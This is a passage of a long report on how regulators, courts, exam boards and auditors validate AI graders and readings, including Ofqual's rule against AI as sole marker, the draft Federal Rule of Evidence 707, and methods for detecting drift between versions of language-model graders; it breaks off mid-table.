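Some direct evidence supports the tool. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the 2024 paper on its development, found that its scores strongly predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis survived without their disease progressing. Those scores were continuous, finer than the whole-number grades that the EMA qualified. The finding also links scores to outcomes only at the level of individual patients. Trial-level evidence would require data on many treatments.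 According to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*, there were two approved MASH drugs when the FDA qualified the tool.

Blood tests might spare patients the biopsy, but they would have to meet the same requirement. In February 2020 FDA accepted a project on four panels of blood markers into its qualification program. The project aimed to find patients likely to have NASH on a biopsy, so the biopsy was the reference standard. A panel that succeeded could help recruit patients but would not necessarily show whether a drug had worked. In 2025 EMA still described biopsies as the gold standard for demonstrating that new MASH drugs are effective.

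### The FDA's credibility framework

Most AI models in drug applications will never go through qualification. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a general procedure for those that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency issued the document as a draft in January 2025, and the US health department's database still listed it as one in July 2026.

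The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the framework's aim as assessing the credibility of a model's output for a specific context of use "based on model risk". It has seven steps, and although AIM-NASH took a different route, its record shows what each might involve:

| Step | Counterpart for AIM-NASH |
|---|---|
| Define the question | How severe are the four features in this biopsy? |
| Define the context of use | Phase 2 and 3 trials, one central pathologist, one scanner model |
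| Assess the model's risk | What happens to the trial if the scores are wrong, and who would notice? |
| Plan the evaluation | Panel reference, weighted kappa, margin of 0.1 |
| Carry it out | 607 samples for the tool alone, 1,501 cases with pathologists |
| Document the results | Kappas with intervals, including the missed target for ballooning |
| Decide whether the model is adequate | Qualification within the context of use |

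The main difference is that qualification lets any company rely on the result within the context of use, whereas under the framework each company makes the case for its own model and use. PathAI notes that companies relying on the qualification need not submit the evidence again. A company would have to supply its own evidence to use another scanner or to let the tool decide whether a patient had progressed to cirrhosis.

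The third step is the easiest to get wrong. A company could argue that its model poses little risk because an expert reviews every output. But expert review hardly changed AIM-NASH's scores, so anyone assessing the risk honestly would treat the tool as the main source of the endpoint and ask for evidence strong enough for that role.

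## Acceptance in examinations, courts and financial audits

Exam boards, courts and audit firms have no procedure like the one used to qualify AIM-NASH. They apply rules written mainly for people, and those rules differ on four questions.

| | English school exams | Texas school tests | US federal courts | Financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the reading? | A mark for a student's answer | A score for a written answer | AI output that a party offers to prove a fact | A flag or figure from a tool that examines a company's records |
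| Who answers for it? | The exam board and a human assessor | The state education agency | The party that offers it | The audit firm and the partner in charge |
| What proof of reliability do they want? | Human judgment, whatever the grader's accuracy | Human scores for part of the answers | Under a draft rule, the same proof as for expert testimony | Enough evidence of good enough quality, with no set accuracy for tools |
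| How can someone challenge it? | Review of marking, then an appeal | A request for rescoring | Objections, opposing data and opposing experts | The company can answer a flag, but investors never see it |

### England's rule against AI as sole marker

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, oversees about 240 awarding organizations, which set and mark qualifications. In September 2023 it told all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require human judgment in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair.

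Better evidence could remove the second reason but not the first. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking". Even an AI grader that agreed perfectly with the best examiners would not be a person, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before a board could use it as the sole marker.

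The rule still allows programs that only apply marking rules set by human experts, because Ofqual does not count them as AI. AI may also check the marks that people give. For work that colleges mark themselves, City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* allows assessors to use AI tools but holds them fully accountable for the marks.

Ofqual's January 2026 working paper, Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, considers the hypothetical use of AI as a sole or primary marker and concludes that agreement with human marks would not be enough to justify it. The evidence an exam board needs depends on what it wants the grader to do. Agreement is the right test if the grader is meant to predict examiners' marks, but if it is meant to improve on them, a disagreement could be the examiner's mistake, and the board needs other evidence to find out. A grader trained on biased marks may even agree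 with examiners more closely because it has learned their bias.

Williamson also compares types of marking system. The table shows the two that differ most:

| | Older engine that scores chosen features of the text | Language model that works from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Can experts fully trace how it reached a mark? | Yes | No |
| Do its designers control which features count? | Yes | Unknown; someone must investigate |
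| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Can the board specify all the training data? | Yes | No |
| Could it learn bias from human marks? | Yes | No |
| Could it learn bias from other training data? | No | Yes |

Williamson finds no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. An exam board would need evidence from the particular qualification, its candidates and its types of question. Using AI to check human marking looks more promising, and Ofqual especially supports work on it. If AI were the primary marker, people could mark every answer a second time, mark only some of them, or just monitor the statistics, but it is not yet settled how much human involvement would be enough.

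### The July 2026 update

Ofqual updated its policy on July 16, 2026, but the sole-marker rule appears to stand. *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual as saying that "our regulatory approach remains the same". RM, which is adding AI marking to its assessment platform, reads the update similarly. Its *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

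The 2024 summary of Ofqual's policy singled out the risks of AI in coursework. According to a record of changes to the policy's web page, Ofqual (2024) now discusses efficiency, productivity and growth as well as risk. It also promises to keep its rules proportionate and transparent.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomes the update and calls for a move "from policy to practice". The association, a professional body for digital assessment, argues that perfection is the wrong test for AI because human marking isn't perfect either. Examiners get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards use double marking and moderation. The association cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 percent of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system referred low-confidence responses to people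 and kept an audit trail.

The comparison with imperfect examiners is fair, but the 91 percent figure doesn't show whether the errors favor or harm candidates. If most of the other 9 percent of marks were too low, a fixed pass mark could fail candidates who deserved to pass. Referring uncertain answers to people works only if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy, and Williamson warns that it may not. The project's organizers could check this by having examiners mark a random sample of the high-confidence answers without seeing the AI's marks.

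### Automated scoring in Texas

Since December 2023, the Texas Education Agency has used an automated engine to score written answers first on STAAR, the state's school tests, some of which students normally have to pass to graduate. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the agency had trained the engine on 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. About a quarter of all answers then go to human scorers, including those the engine scores with low confidence, those of a kind it does not recognize, such as answers full of slang, and a random sample. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 human scorers, down from about 6,000.

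The other three-quarters of the answers receive only the engine's score, which counts toward official results. The random sample is the most useful part of the human check because it can show how often the engine is wrong about answers that nobody would otherwise have read. The low-confidence answers are harder than average, so they can't be used to estimate this.

The Texas arrangement provides little evidence about language models, however. The agency distinguishes its engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT, and Williamson's comparison suggests that this matters because a system trained for a particular set of questions can behave much more predictably than a general model following a prompt.

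### Does the human check work?

The AI's mark may influence the person reviewing it, a problem that also arose with the pathologist's review of the biopsy tool. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) points out that Ofqual's working paper warns of this risk, since people may check a mark less well than they would have marked the work from scratch. Having the person and the AI mark separately avoids the problem.

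*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* tested the risk on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they said it came from a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. Teachers could then revise the mark.

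Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. Wonkhe reports that the remaining gap from the fair mark was 22 percent larger. When the mark was too lenient, teachers corrected both sources equally readily. If real examiners behave the same way, human review will do less to correct a severe AI grader than a severe colleague, and students will be left with marks that are too low.

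The experiment was a survey with one exercise per teacher, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an exam board with trained examiners. But the teachers had the information they needed to work out the right mark, which examiners reviewing an essay lack, so those examiners seem unlikely to find an AI's mistakes easier to spot.

Ofqual's paper also observes that there is no efficiency gain if a person properly reviews every response. A board could save money by having examiners independently mark only a random sample. Suppose an AI grader marks 100,000 answers and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If examiners mark a random 5,000 of those answers without error, the board can estimate the grader's error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and use that estimate to decide whether to trust the grader. The board will also correct about 250 of the grader's 5,000 wrong marks, but the other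 4,750 will remain uncorrected.

### Challenging a mark

Those students depend on reviews and appeals. In England, schools can ask an exam board to review the marking of GCSEs and A levels, the main school qualifications, and can then appeal. The reviewer corrects marking errors but does not replace one reasonable judgment with another. This deference makes sense when a trained examiner gave the original mark. If an AI system gave it, it is not obvious whose judgment the reviewer would be deferring to.

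The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles university students' complaints in England and Wales, can't consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgment, which it defines as a judgment on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe argues that this exemption applies only if an expert has formed a view of the work. The OIA can examine whether a person or a program decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

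In a case the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI detection tool's result. Universities will find it harder to rely on the marker's account once AI is officially part of marking. Wonkhe's argument is a commentator's reading of the rules and not a ruling, but a university that adopts AI marking would be wise to keep a record of what the academic did.

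According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, Ofqual tells awarding organizations to treat detection tools as sources of evidence and not to decide malpractice cases on their readings alone, because the tools can give false positives and false negatives. An accused student can therefore answer with drafts, notes or an explanation of the work.

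In Texas, families have been able to request a rescore for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. The student can get a second scoring without first proving a mistake, but only if the family knows about the option and can risk the money.

### The gap that Rule 707 would close

US federal courts have no general requirement that a person make the judgment. They ask the party offering evidence to show that it is good enough for a judge or jury to hear. For expert witnesses, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four conditions:

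1. The testimony will help the judge or jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

If an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, Rule 702 applies, and the party offering the testimony must show that each of the rule's conditions is more likely than not to hold. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. An employee who only ran a facial recognition system could present its result in court without knowing how the system works. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

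The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply the four conditions to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony.

Suppose a customer sues the company over one purchase by its purchasing agent and offers as evidence that the deception grader flagged the transcript. The grader has 85 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, but only 40 percent of the transcripts it flagged in the earlier example were deceptive, so based on the flag alone, deception would be less likely than not. The customer would also struggle to meet the fourth condition, because the grader's context of use rules out accusations about single transcripts. In a lawsuit about how often the agent deceives customers, the corrected rate and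 its interval would be much better evidence.

### Where a grader falls

The draft published in 2025 exempted basic scientific instruments so that lawyers would not argue over each one. The committee's note gave examples such as a mercury thermometer and an electronic scale.

An AI grader is a different kind of instrument from a thermometer, because no theory predicts its scores the way physics predicts a thermometer's readings, and its calibration usually traces back to human judgment.

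The rule covers a grader outside the exemption only if its output would be expert testimony coming from a witness. A party could argue that a label on one transcript needs no expertise, because any careful reader can tell whether a message misleads a customer. This argument seems weak, since the label is only useful if someone can explain how often the grader is wrong, and the opposing party could reply that the jury should read the transcript instead. A deception rate calculated from 1,000 labels and corrected for the grader's errors is clearly expert work.

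The committee has since redrafted the rule and dropped the exemption. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. This definition includes an AI grader but not a mercury thermometer. A literal reading could still include digital thermometers that predict the final temperature from the first few seconds of warming. A separate clause would probably exempt them, because it excludes facts that a court can accept without proof.

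### What the redraft asks for

Under the redraft, a party would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

The accompanying note lists what a court would usually consider. Much of the list could serve as a plan for validating a grader:

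- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and whether the opponent has access to it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

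If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert shows how developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate. This approach gives significant weight to accuracy, whereas Ofqual's present rule would reject the same system as a sole marker however low its error rate was.

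An opponent could respond with studies, data or an expert, or show that the system has contradicted itself. A simple way to look for contradictions would be to run the grader again with the answers in a different order or with reworded instructions. The committee still worries that nobody can cross-examine the output. In its note, it suggests that judges tell juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

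The burden works differently for deepfakes, where the dispute is whether a recording is genuine. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would first require the party alleging a fake to present some evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has held this draft back because few courts have faced the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with such a challenge.

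### Objections and delay

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony on Rule 707 at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The most common complaint was about the term "machine-generated". WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, noted that the term, taken literally, would cover a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her term seems to distinguish an AI grader from a printer better, because it depends on whether the machine has made an inference.

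Critics also disagreed about timing. Some saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. NACDL (2026), which represents criminal defense lawyers, supported action in principle but asked for a pause because the technology was changing quickly.

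Another objection was that the rule might encourage parties to replace experts with AI. Roth answered that the current rules already allow AI evidence without an expert, so the proposal would add a safeguard. Others wanted standards written for machines instead of Rule 702's language about human experts. The committee was concerned that AI evidence would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

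On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It sent its report to the parent committee for a meeting on June 3 and 4, but neither recommended the original draft nor asked to publish the new one. It planned to consult technical experts at a meeting in the fall, which Lexvisio (2026) dates to October 15. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the purpose of the fall meeting is to decide whether the two AI rules are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

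The project's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it because of the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee had already agreed that the redraft would need another round of public comment, so even a favorable decision in October could not have brought it into force by now. The law firm Baker Botts points out that federal lawyers meanwhile have no uniform guidance on such evidence. A person's protection against an AI reading will depend partly on how the other side presents the reading and which judge hears the objection.

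### Evidence in a financial audit

Auditors have to collect sufficient and appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and auditors need more when the risk that the accounts are wrong is higher. It is appropriate if it is reliable and relevant to the question. International and US standards define these terms in much the same way. Under either set of standards, collecting more evidence does not necessarily make up for its poor quality.

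An AI grader can easily produce a large amount of evidence. Suppose an auditor uses one with the same error rates as the deception grader to read all 10,000 of a company's invoices, 20 of which are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Genuine | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 516 | 9,484 | 10,000 |

Only about 3 percent of the flagged invoices are fraudulent. That is tolerable if staff compare every flagged invoice with contracts and delivery records, because they then use the flag only to decide which invoices to check. The 9,484 unflagged invoices pose a bigger risk, because if the auditor accepts them without further work, the grader's "not fraudulent" result becomes official evidence.

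Checking a small sample of the invoices the grader did not flag would not prove much. If staff examined 300 at random and found no fraud, they could be 95 percent confident only that the fraud rate was below about 1 percent. That would still allow up to about 95 fraudulent invoices, many more than the grader caught. The auditor could learn more by planting realistic fake invoices in a copy of the records and counting how many the grader missed, although planted fraud may be easier to spot than real fraud.

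Regulators mostly leave this reasoning to the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis in June 2024. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. They clarify, for example, what auditors should do about items an analysis singles out and how auditors should assess the reliability of electronic information the company supplies. The amendments set no minimum accuracy for a tool. In a July 2024 update on generative AI, the board's staff reported that audit firms still held their people responsible for work done with it.

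In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council reported that the UK's six largest audit firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. A firm might therefore know how many of its audits used a tool without knowing whether those audits found more errors. This gap is partly excusable because nobody knows how many errors a typical set of accounts contains, but firms could still compare the tool with experienced auditors on old files in which errors later came to light.

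When an AI tool wrongly flags a transaction, the company under audit can easily challenge it by producing a contract or a receipt. The company has no reason to complain when the tool misses a misstatement that makes its accounts look better. The investors and lenders who would lose money from that mistake see only the auditor's opinion, not the tool's readings. They depend on inspections by the regulator or, after a collapse, on the courts. Students can at least see their marks and complain, so auditors have a stronger reason than exam boards to measure for themselves how often their tools miss something.

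### Human judgment or demonstrated accuracy

Ofqual requires human judgment, while the draft evidence rule would ultimately accept proof of accuracy. Audit standards require an accountable person but let that person decide how much to rely on a tool's output.

There are good reasons for Ofqual's approach. Validation covers only the conditions tested, and a student may give a good answer that nobody anticipated. An examiner can recognize such an answer, explain the mark and answer questions about it. A single AI grader's bias would also affect every student, not just the share that one examiner marks. Ofqual's chief regulator wrote in Tes in January 2026 that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work. Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of AI. That loss would also affect testing, because a board that stopped employing examiners would soon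 have nobody to build a reference standard for its AI graders.

However, requiring human judgment doesn't guarantee good judgment. Pathologists' agreement on some biopsy features, measured by kappa, was low, and no exam rule described here requires each examiner to publish an error rate. A reviewer who approves the AI's mark after a few seconds may formally meet the requirement while adding almost nothing. If a tested AI grader gave fairer marks than the present system, banning it would preserve the procedure but leave students with less fair marks. A standard based on accuracy could also rule out a poor human process, which a rule about who does the marking cannot do.

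The dispute depends heavily on whether reviewers correct the grader's mistakes, which an institution could measure by planting wrong marks among those its reviewers see. If a grader gets 10 percent of answers wrong and reviewers fix four-fifths of those, 2 percent remain wrong. If they fix only a fifth, 8 percent remain wrong and the human check is mostly a formality. Given what happened with the Greek teachers, the institution should count marks that are too harsh separately from those that are too lenient. It should also count correct marks that reviewers change to wrong ones. Williamson goes some way towards this, saying that boards should monitor how well the AI and the people work together.

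On the evidence so far, Ofqual is right to keep its rule requiring human judgment in marking, since no exam board has made a general case for replacing examiners and a student can lose a university place because of a wrong mark. But the rule would be stronger if it also required proof that human judgment improves the marks.

Even very accurate marking would give some students the wrong result, and a low average error rate does not help them. They need someone to mark their work again without seeing the first mark. If 3 percent of 100,000 students asked for this, examiners would have to mark 3,000 scripts again, and most of the savings from AI would remain. Charging a fee would limit frivolous requests, but it would probably also leave more of the mistakes affecting poorer students uncorrected.

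## Detecting and handling changes in the grader

An institution that accepts a grader has evidence about the version it tested. PathAI locked its biopsy model, but most institutions rent a language model over the internet, and the provider can change it at any time. Instrument drift is a change in readings caused by the grader rather than the items. The company with the purchasing agent would see drift as a rise or fall in the agent's deception rate, and might rewrite a sound agent or release a bad one.

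### How a grader changes under the same name

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons why a model can change while keeping the same name. A provider may retrain it to resist a new form of misuse, store its weights less precisely to save money, send requests to a smaller model at busy times, or replace the software and chips that run it. Someone may also edit the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every request. This happened to the Grok chatbot on the social network X three times in 2025.

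Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes cheaply by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The researchers send the letter "x" several times, average the returned values and compare them with earlier averages. Because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the old and new measurements together and count how often a random split produces an equally large difference. In their tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Running it hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

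They monitored 189 live services from 10 providers for more than four months. Each service changed about 2.2 times a year at Fireworks and about 0.8 times a year at Chutes. The method works only with services that return these values, and 23 percent of those reachable through the gateway OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) covers the harder case where users see only the text of the answers.

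This kind of alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the scores have changed. A small retraining step might leave every essay score unchanged. The alarm is most useful as a signal to regrade some items with known scores.

### Three ways a new version can fail

When readings shift after an update, the new grader may be more accurate or differently biased, or the parser may be handling its output differently. Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy figures alone can't separate these explanations. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, sort the changes by what an institution can do about them. Suppose a funder accepts research proposals that score at least 7, and the old version of its grader has three possible successors:

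| Proposal | Old version | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

If the origin moves, every score falls by 1, and the funder accepts only A instead of A, B and C. Adding 1 to the new scores restores the old decisions.

If the order changes, the average can stay at 6.5 even though the funder now accepts B and D, so anyone watching only the average would miss the change. No formula can turn the old scores into the new ones, because B and C both had 7 and now have 8 and 5. The funder has to keep the old version of the grader or rescore every proposal with the new one.

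If the grader loses resolution, all four proposals get a 7. No correction can recover the differences between the proposals from identical scores, so the funder should withhold the grader.

### Three updates on a frozen pool

Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. Their pool was 348 proposals drawn from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had recorded soundness scores and flaws. They set aside 48 as anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, and used the rest to check whether the anchors gave accurate results.

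| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift outside the anchors, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (possibly chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors, in standard deviations | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Tied pairs of proposals | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
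| Main failure | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |

Many people expect newer graders to be stricter, but two of these three became more lenient.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, though its written justifications still differed between proposals. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, the model listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. It failed only at the last step, turning an assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version could still distinguish good items from bad in a set of code reviews. Institutions therefore have to test a new version with their own prompts and their own kind of material.

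The 59 percent figure overstates how much the update reordered the proposals. Many scores were tied, so the top 30 percent depends heavily on how the software breaks ties. The old version, Mistral Small 3.1, was also noisy, and 38 percent of its top group changed when it scored the proposals twice. A second comparison, on 220 proposals, put the turnover for the three updates between 34 and 52 percent. That was 12 to 35 percentage points more than repeat scoring by unchanged versions would produce, so the updates did reorder the proposals.

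Gemma's average score shifted only slightly because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version, Gemma 4, was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. A change in how a grader ranks proposals can be an improvement. Of the six versions, Gemma 4 followed the human soundness scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A funder might well want to switch to it, but would have to rescore its old proposals before comparing them with new ones.

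Calibration could only partly correct even Qwen, the clearest case of a moved origin. It could remove most of the average shift, but a straight-line correction fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8 percent of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores had moved. Giving both versions the same basic facts about each proposal did not help much either, so differences in factual knowledge do not seem to explain the gap.

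Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls on the anchors and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the grader still tell items apart? | More than half the scores on one value, or a gap between sound and flawed items below 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself on repeat scoring | Rescore, or keep the old version |
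| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of decisions at the pass mark differ | Calibrate on the anchors |

Applied literally, the check for a changed order would flag almost every update. In all four pairs of versions with repeat scores, each version agreed more with its own repeat scores than with the other version's scores. Zhang and Yang treat two of these pairs, Qwen and a later test of GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.5, mainly as moved origins. The kinds of failure evidently occur together, so an institution has to decide beforehand how much reordering it can accept. A company that publishes an average can accept more reordering than a funder that picks the top 30 percent.

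### The same papers under successive versions

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found much larger shifts in commercial models. In November 2026, twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using its official form. The form asks for a rating from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favors acceptance. Guo then compared an earlier and a later version on randomly drawn papers:

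| | Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 183 | 60 |
| Accepted by the earlier version | 62% | 68% |
| Accepted by the later version | 10% | 15% |
| Drop, in percentage points | 52 | 53 |
| Papers that moved from accept to reject | 95 | 32 |
| Papers that moved from reject to accept | 0 | 0 |

About 24 percent of the conference's initial human ratings favored acceptance, so by that standard the earlier versions were far too lenient and the later ones somewhat too harsh. Chance explains little of the difference between versions, since rerunning the same version changed the decision on at most 5 of 24 papers. When the prompt stated that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 still accepted 92 percent of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent.

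The rankings changed much less. Each model also estimated every paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 other papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance shares differed by 44 points. If each version accepted the top 30 percent by its own percentiles, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using the raw ratings.

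The change is mostly a uniform shift in scores. Two runs of the same Opus version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, so some papers also changed rank. Even with the percentile rule, the versions would share only about 12 of the 17 papers that each selects, and whether the others were selected would depend on when the conference updated its software.

Some of the ratings had also become less able to distinguish between papers. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. On papers from the previous year, that model's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, but its percentiles ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 66 percent of the time. Asking a grader to use a finer scale may therefore recover differences that a coarse scale hides.

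### Where the drift arose

A review consists of a critique and a rating based on it. To find out which had changed, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the critiques and had each version rate both its own and the other version's, without seeing the papers. This splits the drop into three parts:

| Part of the change, in percentage points | Claude Opus, 79 papers | Gemini, 24 papers |
|---|---|---|
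| The later version writes different critiques | −35 | −51 |
| The later version rates the same critique differently | +14 | +1 |
| The later version adds less to the rating that its critique alone would earn | −30 | −21 |
| Total | −51 | −71 |

For example, Opus 4.6 accepted 65 percent of the papers in its full reviews but 28 percent when it rated its own critiques alone, a difference of 37 percentage points. For Opus 5.5, the difference was 7 points.

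Most of the drift in the Gemini models arose in the critiques, while in the Opus models the critiques and the step to the final rating contributed about equally. Tone explained only part of the critiques' effect, since 24 of the 35 points remained after another model rewrote the Opus critiques in neutral language. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample against the papers and found support for 83 percent of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87 percent of those listed by Opus 4.6.

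The later version therefore seems to find more real faults, although that check relies on another AI model. A conference could restore its old acceptance share by moving its pass mark, but the ratings would still be based on partly different criticisms. The split also depends on whether the scoring model can see the paper as well as the critiques. When it could, Opus 5.5 rated the same critiques more harshly than Opus 4.6 did, rather than more leniently.

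None of this shows which version is closer to the conference's own judgment. The decisions are due on December 16, 2026, and Guo has preregistered the comparisons. They include tests of whether a model's percentiles predict acceptance as well as a single human reviewer's first score does, and whether the two Opus versions rank the papers equally well. No model can have memorized the decisions, because they did not exist when developers trained the models.

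### A worse product or a changed grader

Guo could hold the papers fixed, but a company monitoring a live product gets new items every day. If scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with frozen human scores:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside the anchors and use them for nothing else. Li used 200.
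2. Have the current grader score all of them, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. During monitoring, have the grader score one randomly chosen anchor again after every five new items.
4. Compare each new gap with the recorded average, and add up the evidence that the grader has changed.
5. Run a separate monitor on the live items to detect a fall in quality.
6. Combine the two alarms into a verdict.

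The method works because a change in the product can't affect the anchors. The live monitor uses the same grader, so it reacts to changes in the grader as well as the product.

| Live monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change |
| Alarm | No alarm, or an alarm much later | Worse product |
| No alarm | Alarm | Changed grader |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier or soon afterwards | Changed grader |

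"Soon afterwards" means within a waiting period the company chooses, such as 300 items. A longer period gives the anchors more time to show that the grader was at fault, but delays any verdict that the product is worse.

For the fourth step, Li treats the evidence as a series of bets. With scores between 0 and 1, the gap is rescaled to (grader's score − human score + 1)/2. A bet that the grader has become stricter starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

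1 + *λ* × (recorded average gap − new gap)

where *λ* is the stake, which may depend only on earlier anchors. Suppose the recorded average is 0.50 and the stake is 1.5. An anchor that scores 0.12 below its human score has a gap of 0.44, so the wealth grows by a factor of 1.09. An anchor that scores 0.12 above shrinks it by a factor of 0.91. If the grader has not changed, gains and losses balance on average. If every anchor now scores 0.12 too low, the wealth passes 100 after 54 anchors, or 270 live items.

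With five scoring criteria, Li's alarm sounds when any bet reaches 100. Each criterion has one bet on strictness and one on leniency, making ten in all. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance that any of the ten does so is at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

### How well it works

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with changes introduced after the first 300. One set of streams used chatbot answers and the other used summaries. The table shows how many of 60 runs ended in the verdict that Li counts as correct, with a waiting period of 300 items in the runs with stricter instructions:

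| What changed | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
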